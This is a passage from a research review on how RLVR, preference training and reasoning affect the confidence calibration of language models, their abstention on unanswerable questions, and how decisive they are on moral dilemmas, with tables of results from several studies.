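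ECE on the trained task fell in all seven comparisons after RLVR, but the HotpotQA results show that this can be misleading, because the trained model evidently stated about 100% confidence for nearly every answer. A model that always states 100% confidence has an ECE and a Brier score that both equal its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.5. The trained model, with an error rate of 37%, matched this pattern on all three measures. Before training, the model's average stated confidence was at most 93%, the sum of its accuracy and ECE. After training, that sum was 100%.

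On the six unfamiliar datasets, the upper limit on the model's confidence also rose from 93% to 100%, but its accuracy hardly changed, so its ECE increased. The same gain in confidence went with a lower ECE where the model had learned to answer better. However, the model never had to state its confidence during RLVR, so it may have defaulted to 100% partly because the request was new.

Calibration on other tasks worsens partly because the models become less accurate. In Lee and Lee's experiments, the Llama model's accuracy on these tasks fell by 5.5 points, which accounts for more than half of its rise in ECE. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell by 4 points, but its ECE rose by 14, so most of that rise must have come from greater confidence.

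In contrast, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* found that training on mathematics improved both accuracy and ECE on code, and training on code improved both on mathematics. The upper limit on average confidence on code fell from 87% to 76% after code training and to 81% after mathematics training. This suggests that RLVR doesn't always make a model state higher confidence. Accuracy may have carried over because mathematics and code are closer to each other than either is to trivia. The trained models were still badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.18 and 0.34, so the problem remained in autumn 2026.

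### Two readings of the same model

ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, so Ma and colleagues also measured positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. They tested Qwen3-8B in its non-thinking mode, before and after the mathematics training, on five sets of competition and benchmark problems. They measured its confidence both from token probabilities and from the numbers it stated. The table gives averages over the five sets.

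| Reading of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 49.0% → 60.4% | 0.311 → 0.248 | 0.312 → 0.362 | 0.796 → 0.749 |
| Stated number | 46.4% → 57.4% | 0.435 → 0.372 | 0.426 → 0.363 | 0.609 → 0.532 |

After training, overconfidence was higher on one measure of confidence and lower on the other. On both measures, confidence became worse at separating correct from incorrect answers, and the stated numbers barely separated them.

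Several of the reported PCE values are larger than the corresponding ECE values, although under the published definition PCE is a part of ECE and can't be larger. The reported PCE is probably an average over only the answers in the overconfident bins. If so, it measures how overconfident those answers are on average, and it could rise even if there were fewer of them.

The results for code are also mixed. On LiveCodeBench v5, a set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 22.8% to 32.0% and ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.393, but PCE rose from 0.478 to 0.522. On the much easier HumanEval+, ECE rose slightly, from 0.077 to 0.083. AUROC improved on all three code benchmarks, so the model's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

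### RLVR against supervised fine-tuning

Yaldiz and colleagues compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on the same data. They trained each of their three Qwen3 models on 500 common-sense questions and, separately, on 500 of the safety prompts, and used a second dataset for each task to test the models under distribution shift. Confidence is again the probability of the decision token. The results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B, are typical:

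| Test questions | Before: accuracy, ECE | Supervised fine-tuning | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense, trained dataset | 80.5%, 0.168 | 81.3%, 0.060 | 83.8%, 0.148 |
| Common sense, new dataset | 91.6%, 0.072 | 91.8%, 0.043 | 94.4%, 0.049 |
| Safety, trained dataset | 81.8%, 0.173 | 88.1%, 0.039 | 88.8%, 0.107 |
| Safety, new dataset | 83.6%, 0.155 | 86.8%, 0.068 | 86.2%, 0.135 |

In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, RLVR lowered ECE, but supervised fine-tuning lowered it further. RLVR lowered ECE even on the new datasets, whereas it had worsened calibration on most of the unfamiliar tasks in the earlier experiments. However, the new datasets contained the same kind of question as the training data, and accuracy on them also improved.

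The advantage of supervised fine-tuning may have little to do with the reward, because only the RLVR models reasoned before answering, and reasoning first is enough to make the decision token nearly certain. The experiment included no fine-tuned model that reasoned and no RLVR model that didn't, so it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of the reward.

### Reasoning models with better calibration

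The strongest contrary evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two factual and four reasoning-heavy, and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on all three measures: ECE, Brier score and AUROC. The three exceptions all concerned AUROC on multiple-choice questions.

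Greater accuracy can't fully explain the reasoning models' better calibration. On trivia questions, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, were about equally accurate (71.8% and 72.7%), but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.129 and 0.042. The non-reasoning model put over 80% of its answers in the top two confidence bins. On another factual dataset, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 percentage points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart but still had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246).

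The count of 33 is less secure because the published tables give identical figures on every dataset for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. The figures for at least one of them must be wrong. Without those two, the other four reasoning models still win 21 of 24 comparisons. But the error affects the comparison of Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off, which would otherwise be the cleanest test of the effect of thinking.

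To investigate why the reasoning models did better, Yoon and colleagues then cut each model's reasoning off at 11 points, from start to end, and had the model answer and state its confidence at each point. For reasoning models, calibration on the two factual datasets improved steadily in nearly every case as the reasoning went on. Non-reasoning models mostly showed no significant trend, and some got worse.

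Next they edited the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and asked it for an answer and a confidence level again:

| Reasoning available to the model | ECE, trivia | ECE, second factual dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
| Without explicit reflection on confidence | 0.063 | 0.187 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
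| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Calibration was about as poor when the reasoning led straight to the answer as when there was no reasoning. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from considering other answers, and very little from explicit reflection on confidence. But the edited text reads like a one-sided argument, so the model may simply be matching its stated confidence to the amount of doubt in the text.

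The researchers also gave three non-reasoning models three examples of R1-Distill's slow thinking in the prompt. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell for every model on both factual datasets, without any change to the models' weights. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 on trivia and from 0.338 to 0.126 on the other dataset. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's fell less, from 0.135 to 0.091 and from 0.309 to 0.269. Making reasoning models think longer by adding "Wait" at the end of their reasoning did not reliably improve calibration.

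Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) partly agree in *Thinking Out Loud*. They compared three kinds of Qwen2.5 model, each at 14B and 32B. The first kind was instruct models, and the second was distilled models, fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. For the third, other developers had trained the distilled models further with RLVR, using code for the 14B model and mathematics for the 32B one. The table shows the ECE of the models' stated confidence.

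| Questions | 14B: instruct | 14B: distilled | 14B: distilled + RLVR | 32B: instruct | 32B: distilled | 32B: distilled + RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.760 | 0.342 | 0.222 | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.469 | 0.244 | 0.225 | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| Graduate subjects (SuperGPQA) | 0.514 | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.446 | 0.352 | 0.298 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.540 | 0.265 | 0.222 | 0.472 | 0.152 | 0.074 |
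| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.625 | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
| Recent facts (FreshQA) | 0.436 | 0.523 | 0.514 | 0.438 | 0.483 | 0.442 |

Both kinds of reasoning model were far better calibrated than the instruct models on reasoning-heavy questions, but somewhat worse or about the same on factual questions.

This conflicts with what Yoon and colleagues found on factual questions. The choice of models can't explain the conflict, because both studies tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. Question difficulty is a more likely explanation. R1-Distill was right about 73% of the time on trivia but only 7% on SimpleQA, yet its accuracy and ECE add up to about 77% on both, which suggests that its average confidence barely changed. That confidence was reasonable for trivia but far too high for SimpleQA. For the instruct model, the sum falls from 85% on trivia to 68% on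 SimpleQA. The prompts also differed, and the instruct model declined to answer many of the questions in Zeng and colleagues' test. But even on the questions that all three 32B models answered, the distilled model had an ECE of 0.640, compared with 0.591 for the instruct model and 0.600 for the one with RLVR.

### Overconfidence from preference training

Instruct models are a poor baseline for judging RLVR, because preference training can itself make a model overconfident. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two models before and after preference training. One was trained with a reward model, and the other with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On common-sense questions, both models' confidence ratings varied fairly widely before this training and were mostly high afterwards.

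They traced this to the reward models. They took a response, attached a random high confidence rating (7 to 10 out of 10) to one copy and a random low one (0 to 3) to another, and had reward models score both. The copy with the higher rating usually scored better, even when people had rejected the response. A model trained on such scores would learn to claim high confidence whether or not it is right.

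As with RLVR, higher confidence did not always mean higher ECE. After preference training, the Llama model's ECE fell in 9 of 12 combinations of dataset and prompt. On school mathematics with step-by-step reasoning, for instance, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257, while the model's stated confidence stayed near 100%.

The stages of training after pretraining can together make calibration much worse. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five base models and their finished instruct versions 22,267 factual questions and measured the average token probability of each answer. Only the base models were well calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.042 to 0.400 for Qwen3-8B. Wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95 were 10 to 35 times as common in the instruct versions as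 in the base models.

They also followed one Llama model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR. They attribute the rise in confident errors mainly to the first two stages, because fine-tuning narrowed the model's choice of answers and DPO widened the gap between the leading answer and the alternatives.

The increase in confident errors seems to come at least as much from the prompt format as from changes to the weights, although Huang and colleagues attribute most of it to the weights. In a control experiment, they gave three instruct models the same bare prompts as the base models, without the usual chat formatting. This removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B, though the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models.

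Comparing a finished reasoning model with a base model can overstate the harm from RLVR, while comparing it with an instruct model can understate it. For example, the R1-Distill models started from Qwen2.5's base version and skipped the instruct version's preference training, which makes models overconfident. That could explain part of their better calibration.

### Separating thinking from the reward

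The two sets of findings would be consistent if thinking at length improved calibration while the reward for correct answers damaged it. The first part of this explanation has good support, at least for stated confidence. Yoon and colleagues improved calibration by prompting alone. Damani and colleagues asked their HotpotQA-trained RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence. Its average response grew from 92 to 224 tokens, and its ECE fell from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 on unfamiliar questions. The improvement on unfamiliar questions roughly cancelled the harm from training, since the base model's ECE on them had been 0.40.

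Changing the reward had a much larger effect. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward for calibration as well as correctness, and its ECE was only 0.09 on HotpotQA and 0.26 elsewhere, even when they told it not to analyse its uncertainty. This result does not show that the usual reward makes a model's calibration worse than it was before training.

Testing that explanation requires models that already think at length before they receive RLVR. The distilled models do, and their results mostly count against it. Zeng and colleagues found that adding RLVR lowered ECE in all 12 comparisons, including those on factual questions far from the training data. Higher accuracy doesn't always explain the improvement. On competition mathematics, the 32B model's ECE improved after RLVR even though its accuracy fell from 65.7% to 51.3%, which suggests that it had become less confident.

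Yoon and colleagues tested the same pair of 32B models on different questions and found almost no overall effect. After RLVR, ECE was slightly higher on trivia (0.052 against 0.042) and on the other factual dataset (0.219 against 0.195), but the Brier score improved slightly on five of the six datasets.

But a model that already thinks at length before RLVR can still become worse calibrated. Lee and Lee's Llama model had also learned from DeepSeek-R1, and its ECE on other tasks rose from 0.44 to 0.53. It was smaller than the models in the other two studies and had different training data, and either difference might matter. How researchers ask for confidence also matters. When Zeng and colleagues had the 14B models rate their confidence in a separate turn after answering, the version with RLVR was worse calibrated than the distilled one on all four reasoning benchmarks. On logic puzzles,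 for example, its ECE was 0.227, compared with 0.199 for the distilled version.

What counts as "reasoning" also differs greatly between studies. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the RLVR model that did worst on unfamiliar questions relative to its starting point wrote about 140 tokens per answer on those questions, while Zeng and colleagues let their models write up to 32,000. If a model gives short, direct answers after RLVR, the training may raise its confidence without teaching it to consider alternatives. No study has yet varied reasoning length and reward separately in one model while measuring both token probabilities and stated confidence on the same questions.

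There is even less evidence on larger models. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1 was much better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model from the same company, with an ECE of 0.136 against 0.570 on competition mathematics and 0.324 against 0.515 on SimpleQA. But R1's training differs from V3's in more than RLVR, so the gap could come from those other differences.

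## Answering questions that have no warranted answer

Some questions don't support a definite answer. If someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, a model should ask for the weight or explain why it matters. Researchers can check whether it does, even without a correct dose to compare against. Of the behaviors they can check, abstaining on such questions is the closest to admitting that a moral question is open. Researchers can also use these questions to test whether the effects of RLVR on mathematics and code extend beyond the training problems, which normally all have answers.

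### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets into a test of more than 35,000 questions. The set includes answerable questions, so that a model can't do well by always abstaining. The unanswerable ones fall into six kinds:

| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? |
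| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | What is a current television series' audience score? |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? |
| Underspecified context | How many bolts does it take in total? (with the rest of the problem removed) |
| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? |

Their broad definition of abstention includes "I don't know", a request for clarification, a clear caveat or, on a subjective question, a balanced account of several views. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response met the definition. The researchers labelled 300 responses by hand, used half to choose and adjust the judge, and tested it on the other half, where it agreed with 88% of their labels.

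Those 300 responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so the 88% may not hold for reasoning models. The judge also saw the benchmark's label for whether the model should abstain, which could have influenced its decisions.

The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Most models rarely abstained on answerable questions, so failures to abstain were the larger problem.

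### The stages of Tulu 3

The developers of Tulu 3 released their models after each stage of training, which allowed Kirichenko and colleagues to measure the effect of RLVR separately. The table shows averages over all the datasets:

| Stage | 8B: accuracy | 8B: abstention recall | 70B: accuracy | 70B: abstention recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
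| Preference training | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| RLVR | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

RLVR reduced recall by 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one. Preference training, the stage before, had raised it by 0.10 in both, so the finished models still abstained more often than they had after supervised fine-tuning. Some of the earlier gains may be inflated, because Tulu's training data included examples from CoCoNot, one of the benchmark's sources.

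Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that optimising for a clear-cut reward unduly influences how models handle uncertain questions. The direction of the change fits the incentive to guess, but the change is small and the averages are reported without a margin of error. The RLVR stage also barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the training was light. The much longer RLVR training used for current reasoning models could have a larger effect, but this comparison doesn't test that.

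### Reasoning models and their instruction-tuned counterparts

The fall in recall was far larger when Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. Recall fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 0.46 for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 0.43 for s1.1-32B. The average fall, which the paper gives as 24%, was 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original models' correct abstentions. Average accuracy on answerable questions, however, rose by 3 to 5 points.

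Neither reasoning model was itself trained with RLVR. Their developers fine-tuned them on reasoning traces written by other models, and even without any reward for guessing, such examples could teach a model that every problem has a solution. The Tulu comparison is therefore cleaner evidence about RLVR, though it showed a much smaller effect.

The test procedure may also have contributed to the fall. The researchers stopped the reasoning models after at most 4,000 tokens of reasoning and inserted the words "Final Answer" before the reply. The instruction-tuned models replied in the ordinary chat format, without this cue to commit to an answer.

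Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions from six model families, using questions from AbstentionBench and school mathematics problems with one fact removed. They let the models write freely for up to 10,000 tokens and warned them that information might be missing. Abstention lagged further behind accuracy on answerable questions in the reasoning models than in the instruction-tuned ones. Higher accuracy could explain part of this difference, but the researchers also describe the reasoning models as worse at abstaining.

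The "Final Answer" cue therefore does not fully explain the loss of abstention. The loss is still hard to attribute to RLVR, because the two versions of each model usually differ in several stages of training.

### No before-and-after figure for moral dilemmas

AbstentionBench includes MoralChoice, a set of dilemmas. Some have a generally accepted answer, but others are ambiguous and a model should abstain on them. The benchmark classifies these dilemmas as subjective questions, along with controversial topics, matters of taste and requests that treat the model as a person.

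Kirichenko and colleagues don't report recall on MoralChoice, or on subjective questions as a whole, before and after reasoning training. The main text and appendix tables omit these figures for both the Tulu stages and the two reasoning models. In one caption, they describe the reasoning models as worse "on all datasets", which could mean each dataset or all of them together. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, the researchers have released their graded scores, so it may be possible to calculate the missing comparison.

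The few separate figures available are all for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model. Its recall on subjective questions was 0.73 on the full benchmark and 0.65 on a smaller sample. Inspect Evals' *AbstentionBench*, a rerun of the test on up to 100 questions per dataset, gives the same model a recall of 0.467 on MoralChoice. This was its third-lowest score across 22 datasets, with scores ranging from 0.37 on medical questions to 0.91 on questions about unknowable facts.

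With so much variation, we can't infer from the average fall of 24 points how recall changed on the moral dilemmas. If 20 datasets counted equally and recall on MoralChoice hadn't changed, an average fall of about 25 points on the other 19 would produce the same figure. Recall on MoralChoice could also have fallen by much more than 24 points.

### Doubt in the reasoning, certainty in the answer

One AbstentionBench question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground. The researchers had removed the rest of the problem, including the ladder's length. The reasoning s1.1 produces includes several statements that the length is missing. The model tries 5 metres, then 6, and works backwards from the multiple-choice options. Its final answer is $6\sqrt{2}$ metres per second, with no caveat.

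This pattern was common. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the final answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty on unanswerable questions. But it also found more on answerable ones, especially for s1.1, whose training encouraged it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work, so doubt in the reasoning is only a rough sign that a model has detected a missing fact.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured detection and abstention separately. A language-model judge, which they validated against human labels, read the reasoning and decided whether it identified the missing information. They trained two reasoning models with GRPO on data that included problems with missing premises:

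| Model | Abstained before training | Detected the problem after training | Abstained after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 21.1% | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 18.6% | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Even if every abstention followed a detection, both models answered at least 18% of the questions whose flaw they had detected. Gu and colleagues then trained models to first declare whether a question was answerable, and to stop at once if it was not. These models abstained in nearly all cases where they detected missing information.

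*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models on competition-style mathematics problems altered to have no answer. The prompt included instructions not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. Abstention rates still ranged from only 16.9% for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 54.2% for Qwen3-14B. In the other cases, the models either invented the missing details or kept reasoning until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

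Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the flaw by interrupting their reasoning at several points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model had run out of tokens, it abstained at one or more of these points. The models could also often explain what was wrong when asked why the question was unanswerable, but this is weaker evidence because the request reveals that there is a flaw.

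In a further test that avoided the leading question, the researchers trained simple classifiers to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the models' internal activations. The classifiers' accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. The activations therefore contained information about answerability even when the final answer didn't reflect it, though the classifiers may have partly relied on doubts already written in the reasoning.

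Liu and colleagues also found that, when interrupted, models gave "I don't know" a lower probability if they later failed to abstain than if they succeeded. "Knowingly" may therefore be too strong, since a model might detect a possible flaw but still treat the problem as probably solvable.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably make models abstain when they detected that a question had no warranted answer. Kirichenko and colleagues cut off s1.1's reasoning at five limits between 512 and 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, accuracy on answerable problems improved, but abstention stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. R1-Distill-Llama-70B showed a similar pattern on graduate-level science questions and a third set of mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear trend. On the science questions, its abstention recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and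 0.60 at high.

These results contrast with those of Yoon and colleagues, who found that stated confidence became better calibrated as reasoning models thought for longer. The questions in that study all had answers, so considering alternatives could help a model judge which was right. On an unanswerable question, longer reasoning gives the model more chances to find an assumption that makes the problem solvable. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models typically noted the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning and then kept reasoning.

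### Restoring abstention with prompts and rewards

A system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, can recover some of the lost abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote one that told models to say "I don't know" when evidence was insufficient, to question false assumptions, and to ask for clarification instead of guessing the user's meaning. This prompt raised recall for both standard and reasoning models without causing much unnecessary abstention. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, and the two later studies support that doubt, because models in both often failed to abstain despite explicit warnings in the prompt.

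Training can have a larger effect. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with GRPO on a mixture in which about 60% of the questions were unanswerable. A language-model judge counted abstention as the correct response to those. The researchers compared three rewards: one for accuracy alone, one that also penalised length, and a new one that penalised reasoning after the model had noted that information was missing. The new reward was

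$$r = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc} - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n},$$

where acc is 1 for a correct answer or appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, $n$ is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and $k$ is the position of the first sentence that notes missing information. If the reasoning has 20 sentences, notes the gap in the fifth and ends in abstention, the reward is about 0.63. If it stops after the sixth sentence, the reward rises to 0.92. Reasoning that never mentions missing information incurs no penalty.

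The table shows abstention recall on AbstentionBench for the models with about 4 billion parameters, and the average length of reasoning on unanswerable questions for all four models:

| Reward | Recall: subjective and false-premise questions | Recall: other questions | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.46 | 0.69 | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 0.73 | 0.84 | 243 |
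| New reward | 0.61 | 0.77 | 591 |

Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention but wasn't necessary for it. The accuracy reward improved abstention more while shortening the reasoning by only 7%. But the new reward preserved accuracy on answerable questions. On subjective and false-premise questions that had an answer, accuracy went from 0.64 to 0.66 with the new reward but fell to 0.56 with the accuracy reward.

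The success of the accuracy reward shows that reinforcement learning can encourage abstention if the data include unanswerable questions and the reward treats abstention as correct, conditions that ordinary RLVR does not meet.

The gain on subjective questions is encouraging for moral ones, but the evidence is limited. Subjective and false-premise questions together made up 17% of a 500-question test set, or about 85 questions. Many of those were presumably false-premise questions, and the researchers don't report results for moral dilemmas separately.

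### Missing facts and conflicting values

The analogy between abstention and moral uncertainty has a limit, which Gu and colleagues' definition of an answerable question makes clear. For a question $q$ with context $c$, let $F(c,q)$ be the set of answers that the context supports. The question is answerable if

$$|F(c,q)| = 1,$$

that is, if the context supports exactly one answer. The ladder problem fails this test until someone supplies the missing details, and then it passes.

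Supplying the facts may not settle a moral question, as in the earlier case of the widow with dementia. When someone asks whether to report a friend for shoplifting, which answers belong in $F$ depends on how much weight loyalty and honesty each deserve, and that is what is in dispute.

The best response also differs. A model shouldn't name a dose if it hasn't been given the dog's weight, but when asked about the friend it could reasonably lean towards one side, give its reasons and acknowledge that others would weigh them differently. AbstentionBench labels responses only as abstention or no abstention, so it can't distinguish a slight leaning from a refusal to take any view if the judge counts both as abstention.

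Methods that teach models to look for missing information may therefore do little for moral questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues used a judge to locate doubts in the reasoning and told it to ignore general uncertainty unless the sentence also said that something was missing from the problem. A thought such as "loyalty and honesty pull in opposite directions here" wouldn't count. A model that had learned to check only for missing facts could find none missing in the shoplifting case and give a confident verdict.

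## How confident language models are on moral dilemmas

Some language models answered moral dilemmas decisively before RLVR came into wide use. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested 28 models on MoralChoice, the set of dilemmas that AbstentionBench later borrowed. Each scenario describes a situation and offers two actions. In the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, one action is plainly better, such as waiting for a pedestrian instead of driving into them. In the 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, there are serious objections to both actions. For example, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help ending her life, and the model must choose whether to assist or refuse.

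Three annotators checked that each low-ambiguity scenario had a clear answer. The researchers wrote 100 of the ambiguous scenarios, had a language model produce more from these examples, and reviewed the results. They relied on their own judgment that these scenarios had no clear answer and did not measure how people divide on them.

### Entropy over reworded questions

A model may choose whichever action comes first in the prompt, regardless of its moral content. Scherrer and colleagues therefore asked each question in six forms, combining three phrasings with both orders of the two actions. For the ambiguous scenarios, they sampled ten answers per form. If $p_z$ is the share of answers to form $z$ that choose action 1, wherever it appears in the prompt, the average over forms is $\bar p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_z p_z$. With two actions, the answer entropy $H(\bar p)$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1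 means an even split.

An entropy of 1 can arise in two very different ways. One model might split five to five under every form. Another might always choose the action listed first, which gives the first action under three forms and the second under the other three. The second model never varies when it sees the same prompt again. To tell such cases apart, the researchers also reported the average entropy within a single form and a measure of how much the answers differ between forms. The two parts add up to the total:

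$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_z H(p_z) + D,$$

where $D$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 when the model answers all six forms alike.

On the low-ambiguity scenarios, most models chose the better action. On the ambiguous ones, most were close to an even split, but seven were not: three from OpenAI (including GPT-4), two Claude models from Anthropic and two from Google. The entropy of these seven averaged about 0.7, equivalent to a split of roughly 80 to 20. Four of the seven tended to agree with each other, and all four strongly preferred to refuse the dying mother's request.

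Scherrer and colleagues suspect that preference training made some models decisive on moral dilemmas. The decisive models from OpenAI and Anthropic had been through it, while the undecided open models had only been trained to follow instructions on academic tasks. Google's small Flan-T5-XL is an exception, because it was decisive without any known preference training. All these models predate the spread of RLVR, so moral decisiveness has at least one other source.

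When a model declined to answer, the researchers added an instruction not to decline, and they excluded invalid answers from the entropy calculation. The entropy therefore describes the choices a model makes when it has to answer.

### Newer models, new wordings

Recent models are more decisive on the same material. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, again using six question forms and ten repetitions. One action in each scenario breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill". For 19 of the models, the median probability of choosing that action was below 0.5. For most developers, the newer releases tended to fall below 0.25, which means they follow the rule more than three times out of four in a typical dilemma.

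The researchers switched reasoning off where they could, and switching it on made only a marginal difference. The models therefore do not need long reasoning when answering to be this decisive. RLVR might still have contributed, since its effects on the weights remain when reasoning is off.

Sauter and Schirmer rewrote the scenarios to spell out the benefits of breaking the rule, describe the victims' suffering vividly, or replace a stranger with a family member. Most of the average shifts towards breaking the rule were between 5 and 15 percentage points. Models that had kept to the rule most consistently shifted about as much as undecided ones.

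Changes with no moral content can matter far more. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent detects a chemical leak but is told not to intervene before a legal review, though waiting may let the spill spread. They wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of severity, and ran every version 100 times.

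One study scored decisiveness and stability separately. A model is decisive if it nearly always does the same thing under a given wording, even if that means always waiting for a human. It is stable if paraphrasing the prompt doesn't change its behaviour. Paraphrasing alone shifted how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points. In that case, the model nearly always acted under one wording and almost never under the other, so testing only one of them would have made its view seem settled.

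### Who gets the kidney

MoralChoice has no human answers to its ambiguous scenarios. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues compared models with people who had answered the same questions in earlier experiments. They presented their paper, *Who Gets the Kidney?*, in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

Each question describes two patients who need the same kidney and gives their ages, how much they drank before diagnosis, and how many dependents they have. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differ in only one respect. The other five involve a trade-off, such as a 32-year-old with two dependents against an 18-year-old with none. The researchers put all 14 pairs to each model in a single conversation, and repeated this 60 times, for 840 answers per model. They then counted minority choices, meaning answers that picked the less popular patient of the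 pair:

| Respondent | Minority choices |
|---|---|
| Humans | 17.31% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.57% |
| GPT-4o | 2.98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.02% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.24% |

"Less popular" seems to mean less popular with that respondent, not with people in general. The figures for seven of the eight models match the detailed results only on that reading. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku usually preferred the patient with fewer dependents, unlike most people, and those answers count as its majority choices. The table therefore measures each model's consistency, not how often it agreed with people. GPT-4o's figure is doubtful because its detailed results contain only one minority choice in 840, or about 0.1%.

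The models agreed with people more when people agreed among themselves. In a separate set of pairs, the models closely matched human choices where one patient was better on every attribute and over 90% of people typically chose the same one. On pairs that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often preferred the patient chosen by the minority.

A third experiment suggests one reason for the models' consistency. Given 28 pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking and general health, several models chose almost entirely on one attribute. Both DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of drinking or health, whereas people gave age priority but sometimes traded it off against the other two. A respondent who ranks patients by a single attribute will find few pairs difficult, so high consistency may reflect a crude rule more than confidence in a considered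 judgment.

### DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3

The table contains a comparison that runs against the spillover claim. If RLVR made moral answers more uniform, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 should have made fewer minority choices than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3. But R1 made 37 in 840 answers, while V3 made 7. The detailed results show where they came from:

| Pair of patients | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
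| Aged 32 with two dependents, or aged 18 with none | 0 of 60 | 21 of 60 |
| One dependent and one daily drink, or two of each (both aged 32) | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| The other 12 pairs | 1 of 720 | 4 of 720 |

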